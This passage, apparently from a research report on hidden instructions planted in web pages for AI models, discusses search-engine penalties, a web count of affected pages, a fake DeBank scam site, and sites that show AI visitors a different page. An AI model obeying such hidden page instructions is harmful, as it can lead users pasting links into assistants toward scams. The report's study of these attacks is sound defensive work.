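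None of the reports on hidden instructions described so far names a site that Google or Bing penalised for using them. About two-thirds of the affected pages in the web count already had their instruction a year earlier, in autumn 2024, a few months after Bing's rule appeared. Their owners evidently kept the text despite the rule, but the count doesn't show whether Bing had lowered their ranking. Checking how the affected hosts rank in Bing would test this directly.

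A search penalty makes a page harder to find, which would hurt a scam like the fake DeBank site, but it doesn't protect a user who pastes the link into an assistant. Sites can also serve AI visitors a different page from the one everyone else receives, which makes outside audits less reliable.
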